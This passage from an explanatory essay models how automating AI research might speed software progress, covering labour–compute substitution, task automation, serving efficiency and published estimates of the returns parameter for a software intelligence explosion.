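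When σ is 1, the formula becomes *L*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*), so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Cotra's square root is the case where *a* is one half. When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research however much labour is added. If both inputs start at 1, the ceiling is (1 − *a*)^(1/ρ).

That ceiling depends heavily on ρ. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project uses a median of −0.15 for labour and compute. At that value, with equal weights on the two, unlimited labour would produce about 100 times as much research. The multiple falls to 32 at −0.2 and to 2 at −1. Nobody has measured ρ well enough to choose confidently between these values.

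The discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, contains an argument against the low values. Leading developers have over 100 times as much compute as they had three or four years earlier. If more labour would have helped them then, and labour and compute are hard to substitute for each other, they should now have far more compute than their labour can use well, and adding labour should speed them up enormously. So anyone who believes in tight compute bottlenecks seems to have to say that extra researchers would have been nearly useless a few years ago, which is hard to believe.

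Suppose that infrastructure makes up a fifth of research work (an invented figure, since nobody has published a real one), and that agents can do an unlimited amount of it. Suppose also that human engineers move to the other four-fifths and are equally good at it, while the compute for experiments stays the same.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for the most that labour can then achieve. If AI does a share α of the tasks and never runs short of compute,

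effective labour = human labour × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is now the elasticity between different research tasks. If tasks can't replace one another at all, this reduces to Amdahl's law, and automating a fifth of the work makes labour 1.25 times as productive. With some substitution, the gain is larger, because cheap engineering can stand in for part of the other work. Agents could build every variant that a researcher is considering, for example, so that the researcher doesn't have to choose between them in advance.

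METR assumes no substitution between tasks. The AI Futures Project's value of ρ for tasks, about −2, gives an elasticity of 0.33, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. The last two columns apply the labour–compute formula with σ = 1 and two different weights on labour:

| Elasticity between tasks | Effective labour | Research output, labour's weight ½ | Research output, labour's weight ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25× | 1.12× | 1.08× |
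| 0.33 | 1.40× | 1.18× | 1.12× |
| 0.61 | 1.77× | 1.33× | 1.21× |

Unlimited infrastructure labour would therefore raise research output by between 8% and 33%. METR thinks labour's weight could be as low as 0.12, which would reduce the gain to just 3% with no substitution. These gains are useful, but none is close to a doubling. They would be larger if infrastructure's share were larger, or if agents could also do other research tasks.

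Substitution between tasks also makes Cotra's tenfold estimate for research labour more plausible. With an elasticity of 0.61 and plenty of compute to run the agents, AI would have to take over only 59% of the work rather than 90%. A share of 59% is much easier to reconcile with agents that still do poorly as independent researchers.

### Why automation also needs efficient serving

Agents run on chips, so compute limits how much labour a developer can get from them, even on tasks the agents do well. Tadepalli's model accounts for this limit by separating capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of compute produces on those tasks.

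Suppose a developer's chips can run enough agents to equal its human research staff. In the model, the developer benefits from automating more tasks until AI can do half of them. Beyond that point, it would have too few agents for all the tasks AI can do, so it would put people back on some of them. Total research output would stay at twice what the staff could produce alone until the agents became more efficient.

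Faster serving software raises that limit by increasing the AI labour that the same chips can supply. If they can run 1.33 times as many agents, total research output can rise from 2 to 2.33 times what the staff produce alone, provided that AI can do at least 57% of the tasks.

Greater efficiency can't make up for a lack of capability, however. Tadepalli points out that simpler models treat research as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the task-based model, adding more weak agents doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

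### The returns parameter

Forecasts of runaway progress usually assume that AI does all of the research. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

Suppose the number of chips is fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers, and for simplicity assume that they do twice as much useful research. But the next doubling of efficiency is harder, because it requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much total research. The time it takes, compared with the last doubling, is therefore

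2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is above 1, this is less than 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, the doublings come further and further apart. The following table shows the days each doubling would take if the first took 100:

| *r* | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 71 | 50 | 35 |
| 1.07 | 100 | 96 | 91 | 87 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
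| 0.96 | 100 | 103 | 106 | 109 |
| 0.33 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 |

If *r* is 2, doubling times shrink so fast that the formula gives infinite efficiency in less than a year, so some physical limit would have to stop the growth first. If *r* is close to 1, an explosion and a slowdown look almost the same for the first few doublings. With an *r* of 0.96, a developer's software would still become 16 times as efficient in a little over a year.

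A faster serving engine counts towards these doublings, but the hardware limits infrastructure improvements to two or three of them. For an explosion, the rest would have to come from algorithms and data.

### Published estimates of the returns

The published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows, measured by the number of human researchers in the field. Software probably improves faster, which would put *r* above 1. Forethought treats the fixed supply of chips as a separate obstacle to an explosion.

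Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, try several measures for Epoch AI. When they use the number of published papers as the research input, their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all exceed 1, with wide margins of error. They also make an estimate from OpenAI's growth in computing and staff. With growth rates as natural logarithms, and a weight of about two-thirds on compute, the calculation is

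*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

Here 1.1 means that software becomes about three times as efficient each year, 1.3 means that spending on compute grows 3.7-fold, and 0.85 means that the number of staff grows 2.3-fold.

That figure assumes both inputs keep growing. In a software explosion, AI labour would grow while compute for experiments stayed fixed. Labour has a weight of one-third, so Ho and Whitfill divide the returns by three. The result is about 0.32, and their other estimates also fall below 1 after the same correction.

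The answer also depends on how fast software has been improving. If it improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, the same calculation gives 2.0 before the correction for compute and 0.67 after it. Tenfold is the current guess in Epoch AI's newsletter. The corrected figure exceeds 1 only if software improves more than about 30-fold a year, which is towards the top of the newsletter's 80% interval.

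The ranges that METR's simpler model uses for labour weights and diminishing returns imply an *r* of about 0.1 to 1.2, and taking the middle of each range gives roughly 0.3. Most of its simulations still end in 2035 with 300 to 3,000 times as much research output. Progress in the model never becomes self-sustaining, but it is fast because developers keep adding chips and people while AI takes over more tasks. Progress can therefore be fast even if *r* is below 1, at least as long as the supply of chips keeps growing.

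*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduces the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's. It represents research taste separately from coding, so better taste can keep speeding up research after AI has automated the coding. METR finds the model too sensitive to one assumption about how time horizons grow. Changing that assumption can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

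Tadepalli's estimates put the chance of an explosion closer to even. Returns on efficiency are 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and returns on capability are 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion requires both to exceed 1, which happens in 49% of the simulations. Returns on efficiency are the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. When simulations are ranked by the speed of efficiency progress, the slowest fifth produces no explosions, while 85% of the fastest fifth do. But the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. Such a shortage is what pulls Ho and Whitfill's estimate below 1, and if it matters, 49% is probably too high.

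*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the loop is now, before full automation. It calculates that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Its estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is about 9% and rising, a rough figure based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. The index gains about 14 points a year, so 9% per point compounds to a 3.3-fold increase in research productivity each year, while 15% would give a 7.1-fold increase.

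### The dispute over scale and data

All these estimates of *r* attribute software improvements to research effort. In 2026, the main dispute is how much of the improvement came from larger training runs instead.

Some inventions help much more at large scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called an LSTM. At 10^15 operations of training compute, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. At 30 times that compute, it was 26 times as efficient, and extrapolating to 10^23 operations gives a factor of more than 20,000. Developers who kept enlarging their training runs would have seen software efficiency rise quickly without inventing anything new. If most past progress came this way, the estimates of *r* are too high, and AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would achieve less than those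 estimates imply.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the largest figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. They also don't explain why models improved so much over a year in which training compute hardly grew. The newsletter's author thinks better data is a more likely explanation. The author leans against an explosion overall, but gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

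Forethought is more optimistic about the speed. Its model assumes that the first AI able to fully automate AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. In the November podcast, Tillman and Davidson discuss what scale-dependent algorithms would mean for AI researchers with small experiment budgets. METR's model suggests that such budgets could get tight, because in its faster scenarios each human or AI coder has much less computing power in 2030 than today.

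*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI researchers might get around the problem by learning to predict large-scale results from small experiments, or by finding methods that depend less on compute. It also points out a gap in the data that matters for infrastructure. Existing estimates of *r* measure training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how efficiently it runs trained models. Nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates.

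If data drives much of AI progress, it could become the bottleneck. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Davidson argues that developers will buy or make the data they need. Tom Reed, formerly of GovAI, replies that AI has to learn skills such as designing experiments and coordinating research from real experience, which takes time to collect. Faster training software wouldn't supply that experience, although faster rollouts would let a model practise more in the environments a developer already has.

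Better infrastructure would help more with the problem of scale, because it lets a developer run larger experiments on the same chips. But hardware limits this gain too. On the training task with the most room for improvement, perfect software would allow an experiment 2.7 times as large, while a frontier training run is many orders of magnitude larger than a typical small test.
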